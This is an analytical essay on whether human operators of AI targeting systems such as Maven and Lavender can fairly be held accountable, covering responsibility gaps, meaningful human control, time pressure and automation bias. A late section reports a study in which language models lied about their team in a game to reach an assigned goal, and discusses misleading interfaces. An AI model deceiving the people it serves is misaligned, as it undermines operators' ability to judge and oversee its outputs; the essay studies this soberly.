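# Accountability when a military AI system knows more and decides faster than its human operator

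## What accountability requires, and what an AI targeting system leaves to the operator

A decision-support system is software that analyses data and recommends actions but leaves the formal decision to a person. Armed forces have used simple ones for decades, for example to work out an aircraft's range from its fuel and speed. An AI targeting system is a decision-support system that uses AI to propose or rank targets for attack; the American Maven and the Israeli Lavender are examples. A proposed target appears on a screen with a score beside it, and the operator presses a button to approve or reject it. The operator here means whoever reviews the proposal, whatever their rank. If the strike kills people it should not have killed, the operator is the obvious person to ask for an explanation. Whether the operator can fairly be held accountable depends on what accountability requires of a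 person, and on how much the system had already determined before the operator saw the proposal.

### One proposal, from sensor data to strike

*Anatomy Of An AI Kill Chain*, which the civilian harm monitor Airwars made with the AI Now Institute, follows such a proposal through a fictional war. An army is watching an enemy town, and its software flags a resident, Christo, to the analyst on shift, who is the operator in this case.

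| Stage | What the system does | What people do |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Sensor data | Scans satellite images for changes and flags twelve sites in a month, including a disused community centre where unmarked trucks come and go | The army treats the sites as potential targets |
| Surveillance | Logs every phone that enters the area, raises an alert on one SIM card, intercepts its text message and translates it as "launching soon" | The analyst wants to query the translation but cannot read the dialect, and the duty translator is unavailable |
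| Identification | Matches the phone to Christo and rates his likelihood of belonging to the enemy force at seven out of ten, the threshold for classing him as a member | The analyst has three minutes to review the evidence, skips part of it and confirms the rating; command quickly signs off and sends a surveillance drone |
| Selection | Recognises trucks and crates in the drone's video and labels four figures as military-aged males from their size and gait | The analyst concludes that the cargo probably relates to recent attacks, and an urgent recommendation to strike follows |

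People make all the formal decisions here, but the software picked out the site, the message and the man. It also produced most of what the analyst reads in those three minutes: two Facebook posts that a classifier labelled as possibly endorsing the enemy, the share of Christo's online contacts who belong to the enemy force, and three sightings near a base from hacked street cameras. There is an information asymmetry, because the system draws on data and patterns that the operator cannot see or check, and a speed asymmetry, because it produces proposals faster than the operator can assess them. The three-minute limit is the army's rule rather than a property of the software, although a machine translation triggered the emergency protocol.

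Airwars wrote the story as a warning and combined every difficulty in one case, but its parts have precedents. *AI in Military Decision Support Systems* (Nadibaidze, Bode and Zhang, 2024) describes Skynet, a US National Security Agency programme that reportedly used phone records to score people in Pakistan as possible couriers for terrorist groups. The scores informed drone strikes, probably as one input among several. The same review cites an estimate that intelligence staff do 85 to 90 percent of the work of targeting. If that is roughly right, software that does not control a weapon can still determine most of what reaches the person who fires it.

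### Accountability, responsibility, blame and liability

Accountability requires at least two parties, an actor who must explain and justify their conduct and a forum that can ask questions, pass judgement and possibly impose a penalty. *Accountability and Control Over Autonomous Weapon Systems* (Verdiesen, Santoni De Sio and Dignum, 2020) takes this definition from Mark Bovens, a scholar of public administration. Courts martial and parliamentary inquiries are both forums in this sense.

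A person is morally responsible for an action when it is theirs in a way that makes it appropriate to praise them, blame them or demand their reasons, whether or not they must answer to a forum. Blameworthiness is narrower because it requires that the person did wrong without justification or excuse. Legal liability is any punishment or duty to compensate that the law imposes for the act.

Suppose an artillery officer makes every check the rules require and fires at an enemy battery, but a defective propellant charge makes the shell fall on a house. The officer is morally responsible for firing and accountable for it, because an inquiry can demand an explanation, but she is not to blame. Her government may be liable to compensate the family, depending on the law that applies. A factory inspector who passed the charge without testing it is to blame, but is accountable to no one if the charge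 is never traced. Oimann (2023), in *The Responsibility Gap and LAWS*, a survey of the debate on lethal autonomous weapons systems (LAWS), notes that people can be morally responsible without being accountable and the other way round, although criminal law usually presupposes moral responsibility.

Verdiesen (2024), in *Comprehensive Human Oversight over Autonomous Weapon Systems*, complains that many writers on military AI say "accountability" when they mean blame. The difference matters to the operator, who may still have a duty to explain an approval after an inquiry has found nothing to blame.

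### Knowledge and control

Philosophers have traditionally set two conditions for moral responsibility: the person must know enough about what they are doing and be in control of doing it. The military debate repeatedly draws on John Martin Fischer and Mark Ravizza's version of these conditions. According to the political theorist Elke Schwarz in *Autonomous weapons systems, Artificial Intelligence and the problem of meaningful human control*, their version requires a responsible agent to have adequate knowledge, including a reasonable idea of which outcomes are foreseeable. The process that produces the decision must also be the agent's own, which excludes duress and undue influence.

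An older example shows how the conditions for accountability can go unmet without anyone misbehaving. In *The responsibility gap* (2004), Matthias imagines a NASA technician steering a vehicle on Mars from Earth. A sandstorm obscures the view, radio signals take twenty minutes to arrive, and the vehicle falls into a hole. The technician gave the commands, but we would not hold the technician responsible for the loss, and Matthias thinks nobody else is responsible either.

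The position of Christo's analyst is less clear. The reject button works, so the analyst has control in a thin sense. But it is doubtful whether the decision is the analyst's own in Fischer and Ravizza's sense when a threshold has already classed the man as an enemy and there is no time to form a different opinion. The knowledge condition is harder to apply than it looks, because it requires adequate knowledge, not complete knowledge. Soldiers have always fired on the word of scouts and informants whose claims they could not check. Schwarz replies that an operator usually knows something of a human superior's training, preferences and biases, which helps in deciding when to challenge an order, whereas an opaque system offers no such basis. That difference is real but one of degree, because an operator who had worked with the same system for a year and learned where it tends to fail would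 regain some of that basis.

### In, on and off the loop

Military writers describe a person's role in an attack by their place in a loop, the repeating cycle of sensing, deciding and acting. With a human in the loop, the system cannot attack until a person approves, as with a remotely piloted drone. With a human on the loop, the system acts by itself while a person supervises and can step in; Israel's Iron Dome, which shoots down incoming rockets, is the usual example. With the human off the loop, or out of it, the weapon selects and attacks targets without further intervention. Oimann cites a UN panel's report that the Kargu-2, a Turkish-made drone, may have attacked retreating soldiers in Libya this way.

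An AI targeting system is classed as having a human in the loop, but that category is broad. The US Department of Defense's 2012 directive on autonomy, which Oimann quotes, calls a weapon semi-autonomous even if its software acquires, tracks, identifies and prioritises potential targets and cues them to an operator, as long as a person still decides which targets to select. The same category can therefore include an officer who finds a target after a week of watching and an analyst who confirms a target rated seven in three minutes. Nadibaidze and colleagues write that a human in the loop "does not guarantee a specific, high quality of human involvement".

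Meaningful human control is an attempt to specify that quality. It requires that a person have enough knowledge, time and power to direct the use of force. An early version, which Michael Horowitz and Paul Scharre proposed in 2015 and Verdiesen and colleagues quote, has three requirements: operators who make informed, conscious decisions; enough information about the target, the weapon and the context to ensure that the attack is lawful; and a tested weapon with trained operators. Later lists add the chance to intervene in time. These requirements largely restate the knowledge and control conditions in a form that an army could try to check.

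The phrase caught on with governments partly because it is vague. *Filling the Empty Box*, a commentary from the European Society of International Law, attributes its success to being easy to understand and to a "constructive ambiguity" that helps bridge opposed positions. The phrase does not specify who has to be in control. The philosophers Filippo Santoni de Sio and Jeroen van den Hoven require that the system respond to the relevant moral reasons of the people who design and deploy it, and that its actions trace back to at least one person with a proper technical and moral understanding of them. These conditions do not require a person at the button, and Christo's analyst could press it while control was entirely absent. *Meaningful Human Command* (2026) objects to the emphasis on supervising a device, arguing that militaries in practice apportion responsibility through command.

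Diplomats have moved towards the looser readings. *The End of Human Judgment in the Kill Chain* (2026) reports that the UN expert group on autonomous weapons now speaks of "context-appropriate human judgment", and that there is growing agreement that people can exercise this judgement before deployment. In November 2026 the International Committee of the Red Cross urged states to act at once to preserve meaningful human control. Days later, CNA's *Nations at UN talks on AI killer robots agree to more talks* (2026) reported that the UN talks had ended in a weakened agreement that left open whether any future rules would be binding.

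### The responsibility gap

Matthias introduced the term "responsibility gap" in 2004 for machines that learn. An ordinary machine's manual specifies what it will do, and an operator who follows the manual accepts responsibility for the results. When a machine keeps learning in use, neither its maker nor its operator can predict its behavior, and Matthias concluded that nobody has enough control to take responsibility for what it does. Sparrow (2007), in *Killer Robots*, applied the argument to weapons. Sparrow imagined an uncrewed aircraft that deliberately bombs soldiers who have laid down their arms, and asked who could be charged. The programmers may have disclosed the risk, and could not foresee what a learning system would choose. The commanding officer did not control the choice. Punishing a machine makes no sense unless it can suffer. Since a just war requires that someone can be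 responsible for its deaths, Sparrow argued that deploying such weapons would be unethical.

Both arguments start from a machine that acts without a person deciding, so requiring human approval seemed to solve the problem. Sparrow accepted that it would avoid the dilemma in the "short-to-medium term", but expected the pace of combat to later force humans out of the decision. Sparrow also saw that a version of the problem remains even with human approval. A fighter pilot may fire because software has marked an icon on the display as hostile, and if the mark is wrong, it is unclear that the pilot is responsible for the result. Matthias had written that a person cannot supervise a machine when it has an "informational advantage" or when it works too fast. He gave the example of a program that diagnoses lung cancer where no pathologist is available, and remarked that if every such machine could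 have an expert to check it, "nobody would need the machine in the first place". The remark applies almost unchanged to targeting.

For years, however, the diplomatic and academic debate stayed focused on autonomous weapons, and Nadibaidze and colleagues argue that this overshadowed uses of AI that may matter more. As reports accumulated of targeting software being used in real wars, writers extended the idea of an accountability gap to that software. *Countering the Humans vs AWS Narrative and the Inevitable Accountability Gaps* (2025) argues that AI in targeting works as part of a larger system of people and machines, which makes it doubtful that anyone can attribute an error to just one or the other.

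An accountability gap exists when someone should answer for a harm, but no one can fairly or effectively hold any person to account for it. In Sparrow's case, there is no suitable person to charge. When a person approves the attack, however, the log always contains a name. An army can then effectively hold someone to account, but whether it can do so fairly is an open question. Some cases are still easy. An operator who knowingly uses the system to attack civilians is guilty in the ordinary way. In what Oimann calls the hard cases, harm occurs although nobody intended it or was careless.

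Verdiesen and colleagues separate three levels at which accountability can fail. A technical accountability gap exists when the machine's design makes its reasons impossible to recover, so the operator cannot give a meaningful account of what they did with it. In a socio-technical gap, an expert could access the reasons, but the operator lacks the skill or knowledge to interpret them, much as Christo's message was on the screen in a dialect that the absent translator could have read. A governance gap exists when no institution presses anyone to give an account, which also leaves junior staff unprotected against decisions made above them.

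The problem is most acute in the technical gap. Suppose an inquiry asks the analyst why Christo was a target, and the system has kept the posts and the calls but no record of how it weighed them. The analyst can truthfully answer that the score was seven, but this only reports what the analyst saw and gives no reason to believe it. It is also a poor defence, because people under reasonable suspicion normally clear themselves by giving an account, and this analyst has none. One could reply that the missing grounds gave the analyst a reason to press reject.

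There are three views on that reply. The first is that an operator who can only defer, accepting a proposal because it comes from the system without judging its grounds, approves under a false impression and is the victim of a deception. The second is that the operator remains answerable because they chose to rely on the system. *AI, Trust, and Teaming* (2026) compares this to a handler answering for a combat dog. The third is that the people who build, authorise and field the system are accountable, since they determined what the operator could know and how much time the operator had.

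## How superior information and speed weaken the operator's judgement

The three views disagree about what the operator owed, but each depends on what a person can do with a proposal before approving it. The operator mostly receives the system's conclusions without the information behind them, and often has little time to ask for more. Superior information should help when the operator does receive it. For example, an operator who learns that a phone near a weapons store belongs to a known fighter is better placed to judge a proposal than one who knows nothing about the phone.

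### What reaches the operator

Much of the selection happens before the operator weighs the options. In *The Triage Trap*, Talbert (2026), a US Army Reserve officer and data scientist, describes workflows in which software determines which options reach a commander, so that a choice among several targets shrinks to approving the only one on the screen. Talbert distinguishes this from automation bias, the tendency to follow an automated cue despite available evidence against it, because in the triage trap the operator never sees the contrary evidence. American Patriot missile crews showed automation bias in 2003, when they trusted automated threat classifications over human observations that contradicted them, a mistake that contributed to the downing of two friendly aircraft.

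Talbert saw a small case of this in a training exercise. Software monitoring a hotel's cameras missed a role-player who left by a side exit with a lowered head and a simple disguise. It ranked that camera's feed below others with more confident matches. A cue from another sensor later suggested that the person had left, and an analyst who rewound the footage by hand recognised an uneven walk. The analyst would not have found the person by being more sceptical of the feeds at the top of the list. Screen layout can also discourage questions. Talbert expects approval to become the default if approving a target takes one click and questioning it takes five.

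Suppose an operator receives a proposal from a system that is right nine times in ten. That figure describes a large set of cases, while the operator has to decide about one. Amoroso, Mauri and Tamburrini (2026), in *Warfare at AI Speed and the Extended Meaningful Human Control Problem*, point out that a statistical assessment of accuracy does not let anyone predict what a system will do in a particular case. Schwarz's example of a neural network trained to tell wolves from dogs helps explain why. The network learned to classify the background, because wolves appeared more often on snow and dogs on grass. If nine in ten of the wolves stood on snow and nine in ten of the dogs on grass, a classifier that looked only at the ground would be right 90 percent of the time and wrong about every dog on snow. An operator who knew only the overall figure would have no reason to trust the classifier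 less in winter, when more dogs are on snow and it makes more mistakes.

Confidence scores for individual proposals are too unreliable to solve this problem. Mikolic-Torreira and Probasco (2026), who favour wider military use of decision-support systems, warn in *Beyond Targeting* that AI classifiers can report wrong answers with high confidence. It can also be unclear what a single score measures. *Applying precautions in target verification with AI decision support systems* divides the process into legal qualification, classification, and identification or location, and false positives can enter at each stage. Christo's score of seven out of ten rated his membership of the enemy force, so it would not have helped if somebody else had been carrying his phone.

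Reading the system's grounds may not tell an operator whether its proposal is a bad one. Schwarz, writing about weapons that keep a human in or on the loop, treats this as an epistemic limit. A person can intervene sensibly in an automated process only if the display shows features that match something in their experience, and a neural network may rely on features that no person would use. The operator may also not know where the training data came from or what it left out. Schwarz mentions studies in which the vision systems of self-driving cars were worse at identifying pedestrians with darker skin. An operator who has never heard of such a weakness has no reason to check for it.

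An operator's surprise at a recommendation is normally a good warning sign, but it is much less useful when the system has better information than the operator. In 2016 the Go-playing program AlphaGo made a move against the champion Lee Sedol that shocked expert commentators. AlphaGo estimated a one-in-10,000 chance that a human would have played it, and later commentators judged that the move had won the game. In *AlphaGo's Move 37 and Its Implications for AI-Supported Military Decision-Making*, Simpson expects military systems to make similar recommendations, such as sending a tank into a town where commanders would normally send infantry on foot. This may be a brilliant idea based on intelligence that the commander has not seen, or it may be a blunder. Simpson argues that because the proposal contradicts the principles the commander would use to judge it, the commander has only the system's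 general reliability to go on, which is a poor guide to a single case.

The way people reason also limits the operator's judgement. Schwarz, drawing on the roboticist Noel Sharkey, contrasts deliberative reasoning, which is slow and suits weighty decisions, with the automatic reasoning people use for routine ones. When people reason automatically, they set doubt aside, fit fragments into a familiar story and ignore missing evidence, and they tend to reason this way when they work with computers. Amoroso and colleagues add anchoring, in which a first suggestion pulls later judgements towards it. For example, an operator who sees "enemy, seven out of ten" before reading an ambiguous text message no longer reads the message with an open mind.

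Schwarz accepts that training and long experience with a particular system might overcome these tendencies. But developers update AI systems often, so the operator's understanding of how a system behaves can go out of date. Formal instruction may also be brief. The U.S. Army has described a planned eight-hour course for the soldiers who will operate Maven (*Army's Combined Arms Command to integrate Maven C2 smart system into training*). Some will learn more on the job. *Building the Tech Coalition* (Probasco, 2024) reports that soldiers testing Maven noticed an algorithm getting worse as the weather changed and worked with its developers to improve it.

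### When deferring is the rational choice

An operator who knows all this might decide to approve whatever the system recommends. *Epistemic Deference to AI* (Lange, 2025) describes a serious argument for doing so, the track-record argument. If a source reliably outperforms you, mixing your own reasons with its verdict risks making you less accurate, so you should replace your reasons with the verdict. Lange thinks this goes too far for AI, partly because AI systems lack the signs, such as hesitation, that reveal when a human expert is unsure. The alternative is strong but conditional deference, in which the user holds back when the question lies outside the system's validated domain, when there is evidence of bias or recurring errors, when a comparably reliable authority disagrees, or when the user has a reason that the system plausibly did not consider. An operator needs information and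 time to notice any of these conditions.

An invented example shows how much depends on whether the operator notices mistakes. Suppose a system proposes 100 targets, of which 90 are good and 10 are mistakes. A hurried operator catches 3 of the mistakes but also rejects 9 good targets, while a careful operator catches 8 and rejects only 2 good targets.

| Operator | Good targets approved | Mistakes rejected | Correct decisions | Wrongful strikes | Missed targets |
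| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Approves everything | 90 | 0 | 90 | 10 | 0 |
| Hurried | 81 | 3 | 84 | 7 | 9 |
| Careful | 88 | 8 | 96 | 2 | 2 |
| Rejects everything | 0 | 10 | 10 | 0 | 90 |

If only accuracy mattered, the hurried operator should defer to the system, since reviewing its proposals lowers the number of correct decisions from 90 to 84. But the review also lowers the number of wrongful strikes from 10 to 7. It prevents three wrongful strikes and causes nine missed targets, so it is worthwhile only if a wrongful strike is more than three times as bad as a missed target. Many people would readily accept that weighting when the wrongful strike would hit a family home and the missed target is an empty truck. The weighting is less obviously right when the missed target is a rocket launcher about to fire on a town.

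By both measures, the careful operator does better than one who defers to the system. Careful review prevents eight wrongful strikes but causes two missed targets, so it is worthwhile if a wrongful strike counts for more than a quarter of a missed target, which hardly anyone would dispute. The disagreement about values therefore matters much less when operators review well, but the decision still depends on it when they review poorly.

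The hurried review still lets through 88 proposals, of which 81 are good targets and 7 are mistakes. If a wrongful strike is worse than missing about 12 good targets, the army would do better to strike none of the 88. If it is less bad than missing about 3, approving every proposal gives a better result. The hurried review is therefore worth having only when a wrongful strike counts for between about 3 and 12 missed targets. For the careful operator, the range is from a quarter of a missed target to 44.

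The philosopher Richard Rudner argued in 1953 that how sure scientists must be before accepting a hypothesis depends on how serious a mistake would be (quoted in Prindle Institute, 2021). The same applies to an operator deciding whether to defer to an AI system. Accuracy figures are not enough to make that decision, because they count a wrongful strike and a missed target as one error each. The law also restricts how far an army may accept more of one error to reduce the other.

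Signal detection theory, which psychologists use to study how people pick out a signal from noise, gives these judgements a more exact form. *Effective Human Oversight of AI-Based Systems* (Langer, Baum and Schlicker, 2024) applies it to people who watch for faulty AI outputs. The theory separates sensitivity, which is how well a person can tell mistakes from good proposals, from the criterion, which is how much suspicion they need before they reject a proposal. *Measuring the Human Contribution When AI Is Allowed* (2026) explains that the best criterion depends on how good each kind of correct decision is and how bad each kind of error is. If W is the harm of a wrongful strike, M is the harm of a missed target, and there are nine good proposals for every mistake, the operator should reject a target when the evidence is more than 9 × M ÷ W times as likely to accompany a mistake as a good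 proposal. The hurried operator rejects 30 percent of the mistakes and 10 percent of the good targets, a ratio of three, and 9 × M ÷ W equals three when W is three times M.

An order to be more suspicious changes only the criterion. In the simplest version of the theory, which assumes that suspicion follows bell curves of the same width for good and bad proposals, the hurried operator could catch eight mistakes only by rejecting about 48 of the 90 good targets. To catch eight while rejecting only two good targets, an operator needs better sensitivity, which requires more time or better evidence.

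Both errors in the example occur in practice. *On the Quest for Effectiveness in Human Oversight* (2024) notes that people sometimes miss faulty outputs and sometimes override accurate ones because they trust themselves too much. The operator's decision also depends on whose interests they consider. Amoroso and colleagues observe that an operator who overrides the system will take the blame if the override goes wrong, whereas one who approves a bad recommendation can blame the AI. An operator may then defer even where the army's stated values call for a rejection, because a missed target would have worse consequences for the operator than a wrongful strike would.

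The example favours the army by assuming that somebody knows the system is right in 90 cases out of 100. In a war, nobody may learn whether a rejected target was a good one, and those who investigate strikes may not find out who was in the building. The example also leaves out everything the system failed to propose, so the careful operator's 96 correct decisions do not cover cases like that of the hotel guest at the side exit.

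### Where the shortage of time comes from

What makes an operator hurried is partly a matter of arithmetic. On average:

review time per proposal = reviewers × hours ÷ proposals

Five reviewers who each work 12 hours on a shared list of 1,000 proposals have 3.6 minutes for each proposal. Twenty reviewers would have 14.4 minutes, and fifty would have 36. The original five would also have 36 minutes if commanders sent them only 100 proposals. Requiring two people to check each target independently would halve these times. The system's speed affects review time only through the number of proposals it produces, and commanders can decide how many of those proposals need review and how many people review them.

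Armies seem inclined to use AI to make targeting decisions faster and with fewer people. Probasco reports that the US Army's 18th Airborne Corps, using Maven in exercises, needed roughly 20 people to match the performance of a targeting cell from the 2003 Iraq war that had more than 2,000. Army leaders hoped to reach 1,000 decisions in one hour, counting both targets chosen and targets dismissed. If all 20 people did nothing but review, each decision would get 72 seconds of staff time, compared with two hours for a staff of 2,000.

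That comparison is crude. The thousand decisions are a goal, the old cell never worked at such a rate, and much of its staff's time presumably went on passing information around, which software can take over. But reducing clerical work does not shorten the time a person needs to judge whether a building is a barracks or a school. Among the risks Mikolic-Torreira and Probasco list is that a system that moves and summarises information well may lead commanders to underestimate how many people and how much time the remaining judgements need.

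Amoroso and colleagues distinguish inherent from induced scarcity of time. Scarcity is inherent when the situation sets the deadline, as with an incoming missile. It is induced when superiors press people to keep up with the machine, as they reportedly did in Israel's targeting of Gaza. More staff or fewer proposals from the machine can relieve induced scarcity, but they do little when a missile will land in a few minutes.

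The line between the two can shift. Amoroso and colleagues describe a fear of falling behind in a race towards faster decisions, and an army that expects its opponent to strike within minutes may feel that it has no choice about its own pace. This argument is convincing for some tasks but not others. Talbert accepts that machines may have to act faster than people against missiles or swarms of drones, but wants deliberate and strategic strikes to stay slow. A building on a list of 1,000 targets will usually still be there hours later, so the deadline for striking it comes from the commander's schedule, unless the people or weapons inside are about to move.

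Schwarz's temporal limit covers both the fact that machines are faster than people and the urgency that predictions create. A system that predicts what an enemy will do next pushes the operator to act before the prediction expires. Deliberating then feels like wasting the advantage the system provides, even when nothing outside the system requires a quick decision.

Nuclear early warning is the hardest case of inherent scarcity of time. A missile typically takes less than 30 minutes from launch to impact, and in that time leaders must learn of the attack, decide whether it is real and choose a response. Supporters of AI in early warning expect it to process sensor data faster and so give leaders more time to decide. Amoroso and colleagues doubt that it will. A false alarm could start a nuclear war, so officers would have to check every warning, however good the system's record. They would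 have to allow for strange perceptual errors that a human would not make, like those researchers have produced by deliberately attacking AI systems. They might also need to know why the system issued the warning, which it may be unable to explain.

Suppose the software raises the alarm four minutes sooner, but checking its output takes six minutes longer than checking a conventional warning. Leaders then have two minutes less to decide. Even a very accurate system's alarms would need checking. If it assessed 1,000 harmless events a year and mistook one in 10,000 for an attack, it would still produce a false alarm about once a decade.

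Officers have to check conventional warnings too, so arguably only the additional checking counts against the AI. Software that clearly displayed the underlying radar and satellite tracks might even shorten the check. Amoroso and colleagues offer no measurements and present their conclusion as a legitimate doubt rather than a proof. Still, an army has to subtract the time for verification before it can count the minutes saved in processing as minutes gained for the decision.

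Simpson imagines a case in which the operator has no time to check the system's targets. Phalanx, a gun that defends ships against incoming missiles, can fire on its own or wait for an operator's approval, and engages targets between 1.5 and 5.5 kilometres away. Simpson's hypothetical future version must engage 1,000 targets within five seconds, at ranges from zero to 500 metres, and fires only while the operator holds down a button. She is formally in the loop, because releasing the button stops the attack, but she has only five thousandths of a second per target. Allowing one second per target would take 200 operators.

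Simpson highly doubts that the operator is responsible for the individual strikes in the way needed to hold her liable for mistakes. The arrangement might suit the armed forces, because it would give them someone to blame for an illegal strike, but Simpson calls it "exploitative" because the operator lacks the time and awareness to make an informed decision. She still makes one real decision, whether to hold the button down at all. She could reasonably base that decision on what she knows before the attack about how the system has performed and whether friendly aircraft or civilian boats are nearby. Approval at that speed can therefore express a judgement about using the system in this place, but not about any one of the thousand targets.

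### How each asymmetry worsens the other

In practice, a lack of information makes a lack of time worse, because the less a system shows of the grounds for its output, the longer they take to check. Woodcock and Dorsey (2026), in *AI-Enabled Targeting and the Structural Strain on International Humanitarian Law*, describe interfaces that conceal layers of computation and make it hard to ask where data came from, while the pace of operations leaves no time to ask. An analyst who needs half an hour to trace an error will not find it in three minutes. Woodcock and Dorsey argue that military planners are wrong to treat friction in the process as mere inefficiency, since it gives people room to verify and to doubt.

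This also limits what either remedy can achieve alone. Christo's analyst could not have read the intercepted message while the translator was away, even with a whole hour, and a translator would have been of limited use to someone already skipping evidence to meet the deadline. In the example with 100 proposals, a longer review raises sensitivity only if the operator can get evidence that distinguishes the mistakes from the good targets.

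The combined effect of superior information and speed can also grow over time. Operators who cannot examine the grounds for the system's proposals approve most of them, and their approvals then look like evidence that the system is accurate. A commander who sees operators agree with 98 proposals in 100 may reasonably wonder why the review needs so many people. Mikolic-Torreira and Probasco warn that staff may also check less because they assume the system "already cross-checks everything". With fewer reviewers and less checking, the rate of agreement can rise further even if the system is no more accurate than before.

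## The view that an operator who must defer has been deceived into the decision

An operator who defers to an AI targeting system still approves the strike under their own name. On the deception view, this is unfair because others have misled the operator into thinking the approval is an informed decision. The operator would then resemble a courier who unknowingly delivers a bomb in a parcel. The courier plays a part in the deaths, but most people would look to blame whoever packed it. The comparison depends on whether anyone deceives the operator, and about what.

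### The argument in five steps

1. The operator cannot check the grounds for the system's proposal in the time available.
2. Refusing to approve is not a real option.
3. The army's procedure and the design of the screen present the approval as the operator's own informed decision.
4. The operator believes this. The belief is false, and others induced it.
5. A person who acts on a false belief that others induced is not fully accountable for the act.

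It follows that the operator is not fully accountable for the strike.

This version of the argument is reconstructed from parts that several authors have published, since none appears to have set out the whole in these terms. The closest in the military literature is *Bad, mad, and cooked* (Devitt, 2022). It adds "cooked apples" to the familiar "bad apples", who kill civilians deliberately, and "mad apples", who have lost the ability to make sound decisions in war. Cooked apples are good soldiers whom an armed force puts where they can no longer act on their own judgement. Layers of software "nudge or coerce them into compliance with an algorithmic assessment", which is different from deceiving them, and when civilians die, society is likely to punish the operator. Devitt holds that a misinformed person is not to blame unless they kept themselves from being properly informed.

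Responsible Statecraft's *Who is responsible when an AI weapon pulls the trigger?* comes close to this view. It argues that an officer who approves an AI-generated target verifies nothing and only ratifies a recommendation whose premises they cannot inspect. It describes the people in the loop in Israel's targeting of Gaza as giving algorithmic decisions a "veneer of authorization". That veneer misleads outsiders such as courts and the public, but the officer who gives the approval may know that it verifies nothing.

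There is good evidence that official language presents the decision as a human one. In November 2023 Kathleen Hicks, then US deputy secretary of defense, said, "There is always a human responsible for the use of force. Full stop." Hill and Gerras (2024), in *Lucy in the Chocolate Factory*, quote this as the American position. The US Army's targeting manual gives commanders final authority over targeting and acceptable risk. Global Security Review's *Why the first AI war is still a human struggle* cites the manual to show that people do decide, and that analysts and lawyers check the work first. Where that is true, the official description is accurate and nobody has deceived anyone. But a manual can establish only who has the authority to approve, not whether that person knew enough in a particular case to use it well.

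The claim that refusal is not a real option is doubtful as a general statement, since the operator has a reject button. The claim has to mean that rejecting is pointless or too harmful to the operator, for example because a superior overrides rejections or punishes operators who fall behind. The moral principle in the last step is also too broad, because Devitt's formula excuses people who are only "partially informed", which covers nearly everyone who has fought in a war. The principle is plausible if the false belief was reasonable and changed what the person did. A courier who heard ticking, or who would have delivered the bomb anyway, has a much poorer excuse.

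### A false belief about the target or about one's own role

An operator can be wrong about the target, for example by thinking Christo belongs to the enemy force when he does not. The operator can also be wrong about their own role, by thinking their review would have caught such a mistake when it would not have.

An incident from the war with Iran shows the first kind of error without the second. In the spring of 2026, an intelligence report circulated across the US military stating that a Chinese ship in the Middle East was carrying components of a nuclear weapons programme (Lillis and Cohen, 2026, *US military had close call after using AI for false intelligence report*). An analyst had used AI in preparing the report, which misidentified the cargo. Military planes were already in the air when the error was discovered, and one source thought the incident "almost started a war" (Keating,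 2026, *Human oversight won't solve AI warfare's risks*). The officers who prepared to board the ship had a false belief about its cargo, but nothing in these accounts suggests that they misunderstood their own role, since commanders normally act on intelligence that other people have gathered.

A false belief about the role is harder to spot, but it can sometimes be measured. In the invented example of 100 proposals, 90 percent are good targets before anyone reviews them, and 92 percent of the targets the hurried operator approves are good. If this operator thinks a target that has passed review is almost certainly good, they badly overestimate what the review adds. For the careful operator the figure is 98 percent, so the same confidence would be roughly justified.

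The deception argument requires that operators hold a false belief about their role, because the procedure and the screen misrepresent their approval. Some operators clearly do not hold that belief. One user of Lavender, whom Hill and Gerras quote, recalled having "zero added value as a human, apart from being a stamp of approval". This person may have been wrong about many individual targets but understood the role.

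The two beliefs also excuse different things. A reasonable but false belief that Christo was an enemy fighter can excuse the killing itself, because the strike might have been justified if the belief had been true. A false belief about the operator's own role mainly excuses earlier failures, such as not asking for more time or not insisting on a translator, because an operator who thinks the review works has no reason to complain about it. This second belief excuses the approval only if the operator would have acted differently on learning the truth.

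### Who might be the deceiver

To deceive someone ordinarily means to give them a false belief on purpose. AI researchers often use looser definitions, and *The Secret Agenda* (DeLeeuw, Sharma and colleagues, 2025) compares several. One requires a speaker to intentionally communicate something the speaker does not believe. Another, from Park and colleagues, requires only systematically producing false beliefs in others as a means to some outcome other than the truth, so something without intentions can meet it.

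| Source of the operator's false belief | How it arises | Whether it needs intent |
| --- | --- | --- |
| The system | Its output misleads the operator because misleading them serves a goal | Yes on the ordinary definition; on the looser one, a goal that the false belief serves is enough |
| The interface | The display makes a proposal look more certain, or better checked, than it is | No, although a designer may intend it |
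| The institution | Officials describe a formality as a decision | Yes; an official who sincerely believes the description is mistaken or negligent |
| No one | Old data, an honest error or the operator's own wishful thinking | No |

Language models can mislead people when doing so helps them reach an assigned goal. DeLeeuw and colleagues had 38 models play a game that rewarded lying about which team they were on, and every model lied at least once, although some had as few as two trials. An image classifier that mislabels a truck has no such strategy. Strategic deception is therefore a concern mainly for language models that summarise intelligence or recommend targets, and even there an inquiry would have to distinguish deception from an ordinary mistake.

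An interface can mislead operators without any strategy to deceive them. *When Algorithms Accelerate War, What Happens to Human Judgment?*, from the Canadian think tank CIGI, notes that AI increasingly affects which options appear most credible before a person formally authorises a strike. Suppose a contractor tests two screens, one showing "71 percent, photograph eight months old" and the other a green box with the word "confirmed". Operators approve faster with the green box, so the contractor keeps it. The box speeds up approvals because it makes operators surer than the evidence allows. That arguably meets Park and colleagues' definition, even though nobody set out to give the operators a false belief. If the contractor understands why the box works and keeps it anyway, the case is close to deception in the ordinary sense.

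Whether an institution deceives its operators also depends on what its officials know. The European Data Protection Supervisor (EDPS, 2025), which oversees privacy in the EU's own institutions, lists wrong assumptions about human oversight of automated decisions. Two of these are that operators have the authority to decide and appropriate means to override the system. An official who sincerely makes these assumptions passes on a mistake, perhaps a negligent one. But if the official has seen that operators' rejections never change the outcome, and still assures new operators that the final decision is theirs, that is deception on any definition.

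Operators can deceive their superiors too. Hill and Gerras, who teach at the US Army War College, compare overloaded decision-makers to two characters in the television comedy *I Love Lucy* wrapping chocolates on a conveyor belt. When the belt speeds up, they hide the unwrapped ones in their mouths and clothes. The supervisor sees no unwrapped chocolates and has the belt run faster. An operator who approves targets without reading the evidence gives commanders a similar false impression, which they may repeat to the public in good faith.

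Sometimes no one sets out to deceive the operator. Hill and Gerras expect officers under pressure to bundle many recommendations into one approval while still describing themselves as in the loop. They write that "we may lie to ourselves about the fidelity of our understanding" in this way. The accounts of the Chinese ship also don't suggest that the analyst meant to mislead anyone. Jacquelyn Schneider, a former US Air Force intelligence officer, told Keating that bad intelligence officers have always left out the uncertainty behind their data. Schneider thinks AI makes it much easier to be confident while seeing less of where the data comes from.

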